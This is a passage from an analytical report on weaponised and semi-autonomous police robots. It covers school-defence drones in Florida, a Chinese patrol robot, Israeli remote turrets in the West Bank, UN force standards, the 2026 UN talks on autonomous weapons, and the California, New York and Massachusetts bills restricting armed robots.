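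The robots might work better or worse against a real attacker than they did in the simulation. The participants had agreed to play, could not be hurt, and knew that nobody was dying. The virtual robots never lost track of anyone or broke down. A real attacker might be more easily thrown by pain and noise, or might be so set on killing that he ignored them. He might also have planned for the robots, particularly in Florida, where newspapers have named the schools and described the equipment. McClurg concedes that a shooter could learn to ignore the robot or destroy it.

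### Speed and mistakes

Marston's case for the drones rests on speed. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, while police usually take minutes to arrive. He offered no data for the exact figure, but his general point is plausible. If a teacher raised the alarm 30 seconds after the first shot and the drone met its 15-second target, more than a minute of those first two would remain. Distracting the attacker for even part of that time might reduce the number of people killed. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use firearms in a crisis, doubted the company's plan to fly the drones from so far away, but told The Washington Times that "any distraction is better than nothing". She added that a killer can keep shooting through distractions.

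The 15 seconds are only a target, though, and the pilots may need longer just to find the attacker. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to locate an attacker who is already moving. The drones also cannot open doors. Their lance can break a window, but not one with a protective film. Marston says the Uvalde shooting inspired the project, but it is a poor example for his argument about speed. Police arrived long before they confronted the gunman, who was in a classroom behind a door that a drone could not have opened. A drone might have helped by going in ahead of the officers, but that benefit would not have come from a faster response.

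Curtis Lavarello, who runs a school security consultancy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the shooter. The second mistake seems especially likely, since an officer running down a corridor with a gun looks much like an attacker on a small screen. Florida also lets some trained school employees carry guns. Any robot that uses force raises the question of how often people and software misjudge who is armed, but here the pilot also has to tell an armed attacker from an armed rescuer.

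The company replies that its drones are safer than a school officer with live ammunition. This is true of any single mistake, since pepper gel in the face is far better than a bullet. But mistakes may be more common if pilots feel freer to act because the weapon seems mild. Mistakes could also be deadly in a shooting, because a student blinded or knocked down by a drone cannot run away. Another danger, according to EFF, is that an attacker may shoot at the drone and hit people fleeing behind it. The company has insured itself for up to $5 million for each bystander injury from a flash-bang or pepper round, so it evidently thinks such injuries are possible.

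The evidence that the drones work comes mostly from the company's own demonstrations. EFF complains that these show drones crashing into stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. That is a little unfair to the Boerne drill, which used actors, one of whom surrendered to a drone on camera. But an actor's surrender doesn't show that a real gunman would surrender, and knocking over a boxing dummy shows only that the drone hits hard. Outside examiners could run a better test without a real gunman. They could stage drills without warning in crowded corridors, with several people carrying imitation guns and only one playing the attacker, and record how often the pilots chose the wrong person.

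More broadly, EFF fears that drones in schools will make armed drones seem normal for other police work. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee said that schools should be able to spend certain federal safety grants on American-made "non-lethal drone systems". Marston, like Smith before him, compares the drones to fire sprinklers, but using a drone requires identifying the shooter, and a mistake could injure someone.

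The drones' planned uses already go beyond stopping shooters. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight, but that they could if one of the students pulled a knife. That may be reasonable, because a knife can kill. But knife fights would happen far more often than mass shootings, so most of the people the drones sprayed or struck could be teenagers in fights. A school that wants the drones only for gunmen would need to put that limit in its contract.

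## Armed robots and remote guns outside the United States

Israeli soldiers in the West Bank were using remote-controlled guns by 2022 to fire tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at Palestinian protesters. Police in Wenzhou, a city in eastern China, have patrolled with a robot that reportedly carries nets and tear gas.

### China's rolling patrol robot

The RT-G, also called the Rotunbot, is a ball-shaped robot with a single central wheel and a gyroscope that keeps it upright. Researchers at Zhejiang University built it for Logon Technology, a company in Shenzhen, according to Futurism, citing the South China Morning Post. tech360.tv's *Chinese Police Test Amphibious Crime-Fighting Robot in Wenzhou* (2025) gives its weight as 125 kilograms (about 275 pounds) and its top speed as 35 kilometres an hour (22 miles an hour). The article lists the robot's equipment as tear gas, smoke bombs, horns,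 crowd-dispersing sound devices and net launchers. Kowatek traces the list to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

The documented police use is much milder. A picture credited to police in Wenzhou's Lucheng district shows the robot on a busy street at night with officers on patrol. tech360.tv described a trial in August 2025. eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous ‘Spherical’ Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026) reported in June that the robot was patrolling beside officers, but the videos it described date from 2024, so it adds little about recent use. There seems to be no published case of the robot netting or gassing anyone.

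Reports conflict on what the RT-G does without an operator. heise online's *Fighting crime* says that it is designed to recognise crimes and wanted people on its own and to detain suspects. RoboHorizon's *China Deploys Amphibious Robocop Sphere* (2025) says that a person drives it by remote control and that the developers want later versions to be fully autonomous. Kowatek also thought that the robot in the videos was under remote control. Neither RoboHorizon nor Kowatek is a strong source, but both fit what Wang You, one of the robot's designers, told the South China Morning Post, which was that it could perform "enemy identification, tracking, and capture after modular modification". This suggests that the basic robot cannot do these things. Most likely, an operator controls it for now and the company hopes to sell autonomous arrest later.

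eWeek reports that the robot has facial recognition. If a later version could also fire its net without asking anyone, a wrong match would bring down a passer-by before an officer had looked at the picture. The robot's own weight is another danger, and the lists of "non-lethal" equipment leave it out. At full speed, the RT-G would hit a person with more than twice the energy of an adult sprinting into them.

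### The turrets at Al Arub and Hebron

Much more is known about the Israeli guns, mainly from *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times. The army put two guns on a guard tower above the Al Arub refugee camp, in the southern West Bank, and then placed more in Hebron. They can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it was still testing the system and that the guns fired only "nonlethal" ammunition.

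Israel's use of these weapons in Al Arub is military policing of occupied territory, not domestic policing. Israel captured the West Bank in the 1967 war, and its army faces residents who throw stones and firebombs but cannot vote for the Israeli government. California's AB 481 requires police to ask an elected body before they use such equipment, but nobody asked the people of Al Arub. Issa Amro, an activist in Hebron, said that residents resented being test subjects for Israeli companies.

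The gun's maker, Smart Shooter, says that a person always decides on the target. A soldier inside the tower watches the crowd through the gun's camera, picks out a person and chooses the ammunition. The soldier can also lock the gun onto a particular part of the body. Software then tracks the target. When the soldier presses the button, the gun fires only after the software has assessed wind, distance and speed. Because the soldier decides whether to shoot, whom and with what, while the software aims and partly controls the timing, the system falls somewhere between teleoperation and supervised autonomy. If there is a delay before the shot, it matters whether the soldier can still cancel it, since the person may have dropped a stone or turned to run.

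The army argues that better aim protects people, because soldiers can shoot at "less sensitive" parts of the body and avoid bystanders. This is a reasonable argument for the sponge bullets, which can kill if they strike the wrong place, but not for tear gas, which spreads to everyone downwind however well the soldier aims. Gas was the residents' main complaint. They said the guns had repeatedly drenched the camp in it, and a shopkeeper, Hussein al Muzyeen, described keeping every door and window shut.

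Residents also said that the guns fired without warning. One student described clashes almost every night, in which soldiers stormed the camp while the gun fired gas up and down the hill. If that is right, the guns did not replace soldiers on the ground, at least on those nights, although keeping soldiers at a distance was supposed to be one of their main benefits. But these accounts come from a few interviews in the system's first months. Without counts of shots and injuries before and after the army installed the guns, nobody can tell whether they led soldiers to use more force or less.

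### The UN's rules for police

The main international standard on police force is the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress on crime adopted in 1990. The principles also cover soldiers who exercise police powers, so they are a fair standard for judging the turrets as well as the RT-G. They are not a treaty, but courts and UN bodies use them to interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds its members and forbids arbitrary killing. The United States and Israel have ratified the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it.

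Under the Basic Principles, force must be necessary. Officers must try non-violent means first as far as possible, and may use force only if those means fail or have no prospect of working. Force must also be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and to the officers' lawful aim. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes the stricter rule for firearms. Officers may use them only against an "imminent threat of death or serious injury", to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest or stop a person who presents such a danger. Even then, they may kill intentionally only if strictly unavoidable to protect life. They must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to obey it, unless a warning would endanger someone or be clearly pointless.

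This standard is more demanding than the American reasonableness test, which does not require officers to try milder means first, but it is less clear about robots with milder weapons. The duty to warn applies to firearms, so a tear gas launcher that fires without warning may not break it. The Basic Principles do say that police should control less-lethal weapons carefully to avoid endangering uninvolved people. A family shut indoors while gas drifts through a camp is clearly uninvolved. A match with a list of wanted people would not by itself justify using the RT-G's net, because someone wanted for a petty theft might stop when an officer asked.

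### Could an autonomous weapon meet the standard?

Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation that helped to found the Stop Killer Robots coalition, wrote its 2025 report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. They argue that autonomous weapons would break these rules almost by their nature. They define such weapons as systems that select and attack targets from sensor data, without a person approving each attack. This definition would cover a version of the RT-G that selected and netted suspects without human approval, but not the West Bank turrets if soldiers really do choose every target.

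The report argues that a machine could not meet the requirements that the right to life places on the use of force. To judge whether force is necessary, an officer has to read a person's intentions from things like tone of voice and facial expression. Companies already sell software that they say can spot a weapon on video, but spotting a knife does not show what its holder means to do. A person frightened by the machine may also behave strangely, and the machine may mistake that fear for a threat. Human Rights Watch adds that a machine lacks the judgment to decide how much force is proportionate, and that it could not talk someone down, so its force would not be a last resort.

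Protests raise a further problem, because the machine would have to tell violent demonstrators from peaceful ones in the same crowd. People might stay home rather than face the machine. If it killed someone unlawfully, a court might be unable to convict an operator who could not have predicted what it would do. Human Rights Watch argues that however well a machine works, it cannot understand the value of a life, and that killing by algorithm reduces a person to data points, which violates human dignity.

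Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works at a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press when asked about the turrets that automated systems could reduce violence because they have no emotions and aim better. Joh made a similar point about fear after the Dallas killing. A machine could repeat a warning ten times and hold its fire until somebody else was in danger, which would follow the Basic Principles more closely than many human officers do. Human Rights Watch concedes that officers violate these rules too, "sometimes egregiously". It predicts that a machine is unlikely ever to read people as well as a person does, but software can already hold a spoken conversation. Lawmakers could also close much of the gap in accountability by making the police department liable for whatever its machine did.

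This reply shows that "cannot" is too strong, at least for the practical objections, but not that any existing machine meets the standard. The burden of proof is on those who want to use one. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the covenant, has said that states should not put autonomous weapons into operation, in war or in peace, unless they have established that using them respects the right to life. No police force appears to have tried to establish this.

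The reply also supports remote control at least as well as autonomy, since an officer operating a robot from cover can repeat a warning just as often. The West Bank turrets already combine aiming software with a human choice of target. Letting the machine choose the target too would mainly add speed and let one person run many machines, neither of which would do much to make force a last resort. Scharre himself warned that without international norms it was only a matter of time before such systems used deadly force.

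### The UN talks of November 2026

The UN talks that might have produced such norms dealt only with war. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members extended it to civil wars in 2001, but the amendment excludes riots and other sporadic violence short of armed conflict. Ordinary policing was therefore already outside the treaty when the talks on robots began.

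A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, defines these broadly as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator doing so, even when they are used in a way that only injures people. On that wording alone, an autonomous RT-G might count as a lethal weapon. But the draft's rules cover armed conflict and would require states to comply with humanitarian law, the law of war. The draft never mentions police or human rights law.

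Critics objected to this before the talks ended. Privacy International (2026) said that the focus on armed conflict left out policing and border control, and argued that military technology tends to move quickly into both. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, made a similar point in August. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warned that police might use autonomous weapons designed to attack people, once such weapons existed, and that this would probably breach human rights law. The ICRC proposed banning any such weapon that a person's presence could trigger. That ban would have applied only in war, but it might have protected civilians elsewhere by leaving police with no such weapons to buy.

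There is no sign that governments accepted it. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September. A week later their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, spoke at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to an automatic transcript, he described the report's requirement of human control as a way to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Austria's delegate said at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced through last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

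The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But decisions needed consensus, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The drafts Løvold describes were about clarifying or codifying the law of war, so even the majority's plan would probably not have covered police.

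A treaty on war can also leave police freer than soldiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for law enforcement. Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty on autonomous weapons that expressly covers policing, negotiated in a forum that decides by vote. Until one exists, limits on police robots will have to come mostly from national and local law. Nine days after the Geneva talks ended, Guariglia (2026) argued in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans lack legal protection from armed police robots.

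## State bills on weapons mounted on robots

Some states already restrict weapons on police drones, though Guariglia's complaint is nearly true of ground robots. North Dakota's 2015 drone law forbids police to use a drone armed with a lethal weapon. Rick Becker, the legislator who introduced it, had wanted to ban every weapon, but a police association persuaded the legislature to limit the ban to lethal ones. That left police free to fit a drone with a stun gun, tear gas or rubber bullets. News reports that North Dakota had legalised Taser drones were misleading, because no state law had prohibited them before. The 2018 federal rule on armed drones now also applies there.

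At least four states have broader bans on arming police drones than North Dakota: Maine, Virginia, Minnesota and Illinois. Illinois's 2023 law expressly covers non-lethal weapons. Published counts of states with bans differ, partly because some states have general bans on arming drones that don't specify whether police are included, and partly because North Dakota's law bans only some weapons.

North Dakota's law also covers only aircraft. It would not stop police from using a ground robot to carry a bomb to a suspect, as Dallas police did the following year. Legislators in California, New York and Massachusetts have since tried to cover ground robots and drones in one law, and have disagreed mainly about how much it should restrict the police.

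### California: a veto and a weaker bill

California's Assembly Bill 2681, by Assemblywoman Akilah Weber, would have made it an infraction (an offence punishable only by a fine) to manufacture, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robot equipped with a weapon. Police Magazine (2024), citing the Sacramento Bee, reported that the bill's lack of an exception for police was deliberate. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*.

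Newsom supported Weber's goal but objected to the effect on police. He gave the example of an armed, barricaded suspect. In such cases, he wrote, agencies "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force", either to drive the suspect into the open or to protect officers.

The example is fair, because a robot that carries gas to a door spares an officer from standing in front of it, and the officer then has less reason to shoot. But the example supports only less-lethal force. The legislature could have met the objection by letting police robots carry gas while keeping the ban on guns and explosives.

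Weber, by then a state senator named Weber Pierson, conceded much more in her next bill, SB 93 (California Legislature, *Weapons*, 2025). It exempted every federal, state and local official acting within the scope of the job. A final clause added that the bill did not "sanction, authorize, prohibit, or regulate" any government body's purchase or use of a robot. SB 93 would not have stopped a police department from repeating the Dallas killing, a use of force that Newsom's example did not justify.

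SB 93 was also lenient toward civilians. It banned operating an armed robot but not building or selling one, and the fine ran from $100 to $2,000. Under existing law, according to a paper from the California Senate's Public Safety Committee, anyone who possesses an explosive with intent to injure faces a sentence of three, five or seven years. The fine would have added little to that sentence for someone who put a bomb on a robot to hurt somebody, though it would have mattered more for someone who mounted a stun gun on a robot dog as a stunt.

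Even this version drew a tense argument over its police exception before it got through a key Senate committee in the spring of 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police* (2025). The bill failed on 2 February 2026, so California still has no statewide ban on police using force by robot. Police only have to get a local policy approved under AB 481.

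### The bills compared

New York Assembly bill A399 (*An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025) and Massachusetts House bill H.5444 (*An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, 2026) are much stricter than SB 93.

| | California SB 93 | New York A399 | Massachusetts H.5444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot** | A ground robot or aircraft that moves and works at a distance from its operator | The same, but with separate definitions for ground robots and uncrewed aircraft | The same, in one definition |
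| **Weapon** | A firearm or other deadly weapon, or a device specifically designed to incapacitate | Any device designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or injure a person | As in New York |
| **Banned acts** | Operating an armed robot | Making, modifying, selling, transferring, equipping, using or operating an armed robot; using any robot to menace, harass or restrain someone | Making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating an armed robot; using any robot to threaten a crime, harass or restrain someone |
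| **Are police bound?** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Exceptions for police** | All official work | Bomb disposal and related training; destroying property when there is an imminent, deadly threat to life | Bomb disposal; destroying property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury; some training |
| **Other exceptions** | Developers working for government, academic research, robot competitions, film props | Defence contractors; research on preventing weaponisation | US military, National Guard, defence contractors; waivers for anti-weaponisation research, education or entertainment |
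| **Penalty** | Fine of $100 to $2,000 | Civil penalty of $25,000 to $100,000 | 18 months to 5 years for an armed robot; up to 2½ years for threats, harassment or restraint; more for repeat offences |
| **Private lawsuits** | None | Yes, with set damages of $500 to $2,000, punitive damages and legal fees | Yes, with damages, court orders and legal fees |
| **Warrants** | Not mentioned | For any ground robot, wherever an officer would need one | For robots with a weapon or bomb disruptor, wherever an officer would need one |
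| **Reporting** | None | Records open to public request | Quarterly reports from each agency, published once a year |

The three definitions of a robot are similar, and none depends on how autonomous the machine is. They cover both a bomb-disposal robot steered by a person and one that steers itself using sensors, which avoids the problem with AB 481's phrase "remotely piloted". San Diego's armoured loader would count as a robot when an officer drives it by remote control, but not when the officer sits in the cab.

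All three bills define a weapon by what the device is designed to do. Tear gas, stun guns and rubber bullets all count, so none of the bills repeats North Dakota's distinction between lethal and less-lethal weapons. A magnet like the one Sacramento deputies taped to their drone is not a weapon, because its makers designed it for recovering vehicles. Oakland's idea of loading a bomb disruptor with a live shotgun round is harder to classify, because the disruptor is designed for use on bombs but the round is designed to kill. A court would probably treat the loaded robot as armed.

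When there is an imminent threat, the Massachusetts bill would let police use an armed robot to destroy property, but not against the person who poses the threat. Press summaries have made this exception sound wider. One Daily Hampshire Gazette report said that the bill would exempt law enforcement agencies. Another said that police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal "or imminent threats", and Mintz's summary is similar.

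New York's ban on armed robots applies to any person, "whether or not acting under color of law", meaning with or without official authority. The Massachusetts bill uses those words for threats, harassment and restraint but not for weapons, so a defence lawyer could argue that the legislature meant to exempt police from the weapons ban. The argument is weak, because police would not need an exception for bomb disposal if the ban did not apply to them, but the Senate could rule it out by repeating the phrase in the weapons ban.

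The Massachusetts training exception also seems to contain a mistake. It is the last of three clauses, and it allows training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", so it refers to itself. The drafters presumably meant clauses (i) and (ii). Read literally, the bill allows officers to practise blowing open a door but not bomb disposal with an armed robot. This would mostly not affect bomb squads, because a disruptor that fires water is not a weapon under the bill.

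### Tear gas for a barricaded suspect

The measures differ on whether police could send a robot with tear gas into a flat where an armed man has barricaded himself. Under SB 93, they could. North Dakota's law would let them use a drone, because tear gas is not usually classed as lethal, but the law does not mention ground robots. Newsom evidently believed that AB 2681 would have prevented police from sending in the robot.

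The New York and Massachusetts bills would bar police from using a robot to gas a man, even if he had started shooting at the neighbours. Both bills list chemical agents or irritants as weapons, and their exceptions for bomb disposal and destroying property would not apply. An officer could still fire the same gas through the window with a hand-held launcher, because the bills regulate only robots.

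The ban on robots delivering gas is the weakest part of both bills. Gas spreads through a room in the same way whether a robot or an officer delivers it, and a robot with a camera may place it better than an officer shooting from the street. The best reason for the ban is that robots could lead police to use gas too often, as critics warned after Dallas, but there are no figures on whether this has happened in the United States. A legislator who is unsure could allow robots to deliver gas only against an armed, barricaded suspect, and only after a named senior officer has approved it and the suspect has had a warning and time to come out. Oakland's order on pepper spray is a partial model for such a rule.

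### A charge on the door

Under SB 93, police could also use a robot to blow open a door. North Dakota's law would presumably rule out a drone carrying an explosive, but not a ground robot carrying one.

The New York and Massachusetts bills would let police use a robot with explosives to open a door only in an emergency. Both bills list explosive devices as weapons but make an exception for destroying property when there is an imminent threat to people. New York requires "an imminent, deadly threat to human life", while Massachusetts also accepts an imminent threat of serious injury. If a man behind the door is about to break a hostage's arm, the Massachusetts test is met and the New York one probably is not. If he is alone, calm and silent, neither is met, and police would have to open the door some other way.

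Neither bill specifies whose life must be in danger. If a man alone in a flat is threatening to kill himself, his own life would seem to count. Police could then use explosives to reach him, and the blast might kill him. The bills also do not limit the size of the charge or require anyone to check who is behind the door.

Both exceptions depend on the purpose of the blast, which leaves room for argument in a case like Dallas. An officer who set off a pound of C-4 beside a gunman could not plausibly claim to be destroying property, but one who set it against a thin wall with the gunman on the other side might make that claim. A court could still find that the real aim was to kill. A clearer rule would forbid the charge if officers have reason to believe that anyone is close enough to be injured.

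### Pinning a person down

A heavy robot can pin a person to the floor without carrying a weapon. SB 93 would not have applied to police using a robot this way, because it exempted police and did not cover unarmed robots. AB 2681, as Police Magazine described it, covered only robots with weapons. North Dakota's ban also concerns weapons.

The New York and Massachusetts bills would prohibit anyone, including police, from using a robot to "physically restrain" a person or attempt to do so. The exceptions for bombs and property do not lift this ban, because they only permit operating an armed robot for those purposes. Police in either state could therefore use a robot to blow open a door in an emergency, but not to hold down someone inside. Holding someone down is itself dangerous. People have died under officers who knelt on them, and an operator watching a screen would find it harder than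 an officer at the scene to tell whether the person could breathe.

Neither bill defines restraint. If blocking a man's way counts as an attempt to restrain him, the trooper who used Spot to corner the hostage-taker in Hyannis would have committed a crime under H.5444, punishable by up to two and a half years of imprisonment. A court might well limit the word to holding or tying someone, since Massachusetts legislators have shown no wish to punish the Hyannis operation. But troopers should not have to guess what the word covers, and a one-sentence definition would make it clear.

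A ban on restraint also does not cover a robot that hits somebody, such as an unarmed drone that rams a man without holding him. A civilian who used a drone this way would be guilty of assault under ordinary criminal law, but for a police officer the question would again be whether the force was reasonable.

### Prison terms, lawsuits and reports

The Massachusetts bill would set far heavier penalties for offences involving armed robots than the other states do. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in custody, with no suspended sentence, probation or parole before then. A second would carry at least five years, and a fourth at least ten. An officer who used a robot to deliver tear gas and end a siege would face the same minimum sentence as someone who sold robot dogs armed with machine guns.

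A mandatory prison term might protect police in practice, because prosecutors would be reluctant to charge an officer they thought had acted reasonably, and juries would be reluctant to convict. New York's civil penalty of $25,000 to $100,000 is easier to apply to an officer who broke the rule in good faith, but it still applies only to knowing violations.

The right to sue may therefore matter more than the criminal penalties. Unlike people hurt by a police robot in San Francisco, those hurt in New York or Massachusetts could sue over the forbidden use itself, without proving that the force was unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. Both bills would make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers, so a lawyer could afford to take a case over a minor injury.

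The warrant clauses add less than they seem to. Each requires a warrant where a human officer would need one, and courts would probably require roughly the same without the clause. A robot could still enter without a warrant in an emergency that would let an officer do so. The clauses mainly prevent police from arguing that a robot's entry is not a search. The Massachusetts clause covers only robots with a weapon or disruptor, so it would not apply to Spot on an ordinary camera search. New York's clause covers unarmed robots, but it applies only to a "robotic device", which the bill defines as something that moves on the ground. This excludes drones, the robots police use most often, probably by accident.

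The Massachusetts bill has the better reporting rule. Each agency would have to record every use of a robot carrying a weapon or disruptor, including the date and time, the target and purpose, whether the robot was armed, which exception applied and whether there was a warrant. Agencies would not have to record whether anyone was hurt. New York's bill would only make records of ground robots available under the state's freedom-of-information law, so people would have to know to request them.

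These bills would have little effect on the robots that Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought in September 2026. H.5444's reporting duty covers state and local agencies, and states generally cannot punish federal agents for doing what federal law authorises.

### What happened in Massachusetts

State representative Lindsay Sabadosa and state senator Michael Moore first filed the Massachusetts bill in 2023. In July 2024 the state Senate added a similar ban to an economic development bill, according to Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences*. The ban evidently did not become law, because the sponsors started again in the next session.

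On 20 May 2026 the House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1, apparently without changes. The only amendment, about drones, was withdrawn, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). The next day the bill went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it there at the end of August, a month after formal sessions ended on 31 July.

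The legislature had just loosened that deadline. A bill can now remain under consideration until December if both chambers have passed it and negotiations on it have officially begun by 31 July, according to GBH's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026). H.5444 had passed only one chamber, so the new rule did not help it. The Senate can still take it up in an informal session, but a single member's objection there can stop it. If it has not passed by the end of the legislature's two-year term in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to file it a third time.

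Mintz had suggested in the summer that the text might be added to the 2026 economic development bill, the route Moore tried in 2024. There is no sign that this happened, or that the Senate has voted on H.5444 since. The bill, which only one House member opposed, is now very close to dying in a Senate committee, though nothing on record suggests that anyone there objected to its contents.

New York's bills are further behind. The Assembly sent A399 to its codes committee in January 2025. A Senate bill on the same subject went back to the consumer protection committee in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *S 3133* (2025). LegiList's *S 3049* (2025) summarises a stricter New York proposal, also in committee in January 2026, that would prohibit police from using armed robots, surveillance robots and any unarmed robot that might cause injury. Almost any robot heavy enough to climb stairs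 could injure someone, so that bill would probably prohibit most of a bomb squad's equipment. In Montana, a proposal would have applied to local police as well as civilians, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

### Why manufacturers want a ban

The robotics industry has supported the Massachusetts bill from the start. MassRobotics, an industry group in the state, testified for it in November 2023 with Boston Dynamics and the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade association that includes drone makers. All three testified for it again in July 2025. The ACLU of Massachusetts also supports the bill.

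The companies worry most about what private buyers do with robots. A speaker at a briefing that The Robot Report covered said "the last thing we want, or that the industry needs," is for robots "in the hands of consumers to be weaponized". The speaker pointed to YouTube videos of machine guns on robot dogs and to robots sold with flamethrowers. A widely shared video of a shooting by a robot dog could damage every company that sells them, including those that have never armed one. Boston Dynamics argues that the bill would protect the public and "bring stability to an emerging market".

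The companies' 2022 open letter and sale contracts bind only those who agreed to them, whereas H.5444 would also apply to rival manufacturers, second-hand buyers and hobbyists. The bill would restrict its supporters very little. Companies could still sell unarmed robots, defence contractors would keep their exemption, and bomb squads could keep buying robots. The companies' support may still be sincere, but it is weak evidence that the bill is right about police, because they would benefit whether or not police were included.

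### What police and their critics want

Supporters of the police argue, much as Newsom did, that a robot with a milder weapon can save lives. In 2026, Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia proposed a federal bill to create a simpler Federal Aviation Administration approval process for police drones with "non-lethal" weapons such as a Taser. Justice said that these drones would protect officers "without ever needing to use deadly force". This claim is too strong, because stun guns sometimes kill and did not reduce police gun use in Chicago. The bill would remove a federal obstacle but would not require any department to buy the drones.

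Sabadosa presented her bill as compatible with some kinds of police work. The Daily Hampshire Gazette summarized it as letting police use robots "for non-violent purposes". That is a fair description of what H.5444 permits, except that it also allows robots to destroy property. She and Newsom therefore disagree about whether a robot may use any force on a person.

EFF agrees with Sabadosa on that question and goes further. It warned in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) that lawmakers had "precious little time". EFF considers San Francisco's ban on deadly force too narrow. It wants a policy that covers both drones and ground robots, prohibits every kind of bodily harm, including pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and physical strikes, and stops cities and states from buying armed machines.

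North Dakota's law does not meet the first two of these demands because it covers only drones and allows less-lethal weapons. SB 93 covered both drones and ground robots, but it would not have restricted police and expressly left their purchases unregulated. A399 and H.5444 come much closer. They cover both kinds of machine and forbid police to use gas, rubber bullets or Tasers from either, but they fall short on physical strikes such as ramming. H.5444 is slightly stronger on purchases because it bans possession as well as sale, though police could still own an armed robot for the permitted uses.

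The allowance for breaching charges may be the hardest to limit. A department that lawfully owns a robot with such a charge already has the equipment to kill a suspect, as Dallas police did with a robot-delivered bomb in 2016, even if the law forbids it. EFF argues that police should not own armed robots, but this would also prevent them from blowing open a door when that might save a hostage. The Massachusetts bill would let police keep these robots and rely on the threat of prison to deter misuse.

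## What a police robot should be allowed to decide

The state bills regulate what robots carry and how police use them, but none limits how much a robot may decide for itself. That has mattered little so far because people have made nearly all the important decisions, but it will matter more as software takes over tasks such as spotting weapons and aiming.

### Who decided in the cases so far

Before anyone uses force, someone has to decide whom to use it on, what kind to use and when. The table separates these choices for the main cases and adds two others. In 2014, Albuquerque police used a robot to release gas into a motel room where an armed man had barricaded himself, and he surrendered, according to an essay that Stanford CIS excerpted. The AnBot, a Chinese security robot described in *Policing Police Robots*, patrols by itself but grabs people or uses its electric riot-control device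 only when a remote operator commands it to.

| Case | Who chose the target | Who chose the force | Who triggered it | What the machine decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque, 2014: gas | Police | Police | Police | Nothing reported |
| Dallas, 2016: explosive | Police | Tactical team, with the chief's approval | Two officers with separate detonators | Nothing |
| Lancaster, 2016: rifle taken away | Deputies | Deputies | Operator | Nothing reported |
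| Hyannis, 2024: Spot sent to corner a man | State police | State police | Operator | Balance and footing |
| San Francisco's policy of November 2022 (never used) | Police | Police, with approval from one of three senior officers | Operator | Nothing |
| Axon's Taser drone (never sold) | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Help with aiming |
| Florida school drones (no attack reported) | Remote pilot | Pilot, once a sworn school officer allows force | Pilot | Nothing reported |
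| West Bank guns | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier and software together | Tracking, aim and the exact moment of the shot |
| AnBot | Operator | Operator | Operator | How to patrol |
| McClurg's virtual robots | Experimenter, in advance | Experimenter, in advance | Software | How to move towards the participant |

Whenever police or soldiers used one of these machines on somebody, a person chose both the target and the force. Of these machines, the West Bank guns leave the most to software. The only robots that confronted people without an operator were in McClurg's simulation, and the strongest force they could use was virtual smoke.

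The table understates the influence of software, though. An officer who picks a target on a screen depends on what the screen shows, so a box labelled "gun" around somebody's hand influences the choice. Clarence Okoh, a civil rights lawyer quoted in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), calls weapon detectors "reasonable-suspicion, probable-cause generating machines", because an alert gives an officer a reason to search someone.

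### Should robots follow the same rules as officers?

The simplest way to regulate police robots would be to apply the rules that already bind human officers, an approach Isaacs and colleagues call regulatory parity. For example, if officers need a warrant to search a house, they would also need one to search it with a robot. A legislature could do this in a short bill.

Isaacs and colleagues think this works for some rules and not others. Rules that constrain police, such as the warrant requirement or the ban on coercive interrogation, protect people from harms that are no smaller when a machine causes them. Rules that empower police exist partly because society wants officers to do certain jobs, and partly because officers work in danger and have to decide quickly. Society may not want a robot to do the same jobs, and the robot's operator may be in no danger.

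They therefore propose three questions to ask before extending a rule to robots:

1. Do we want robots to do this job at all?
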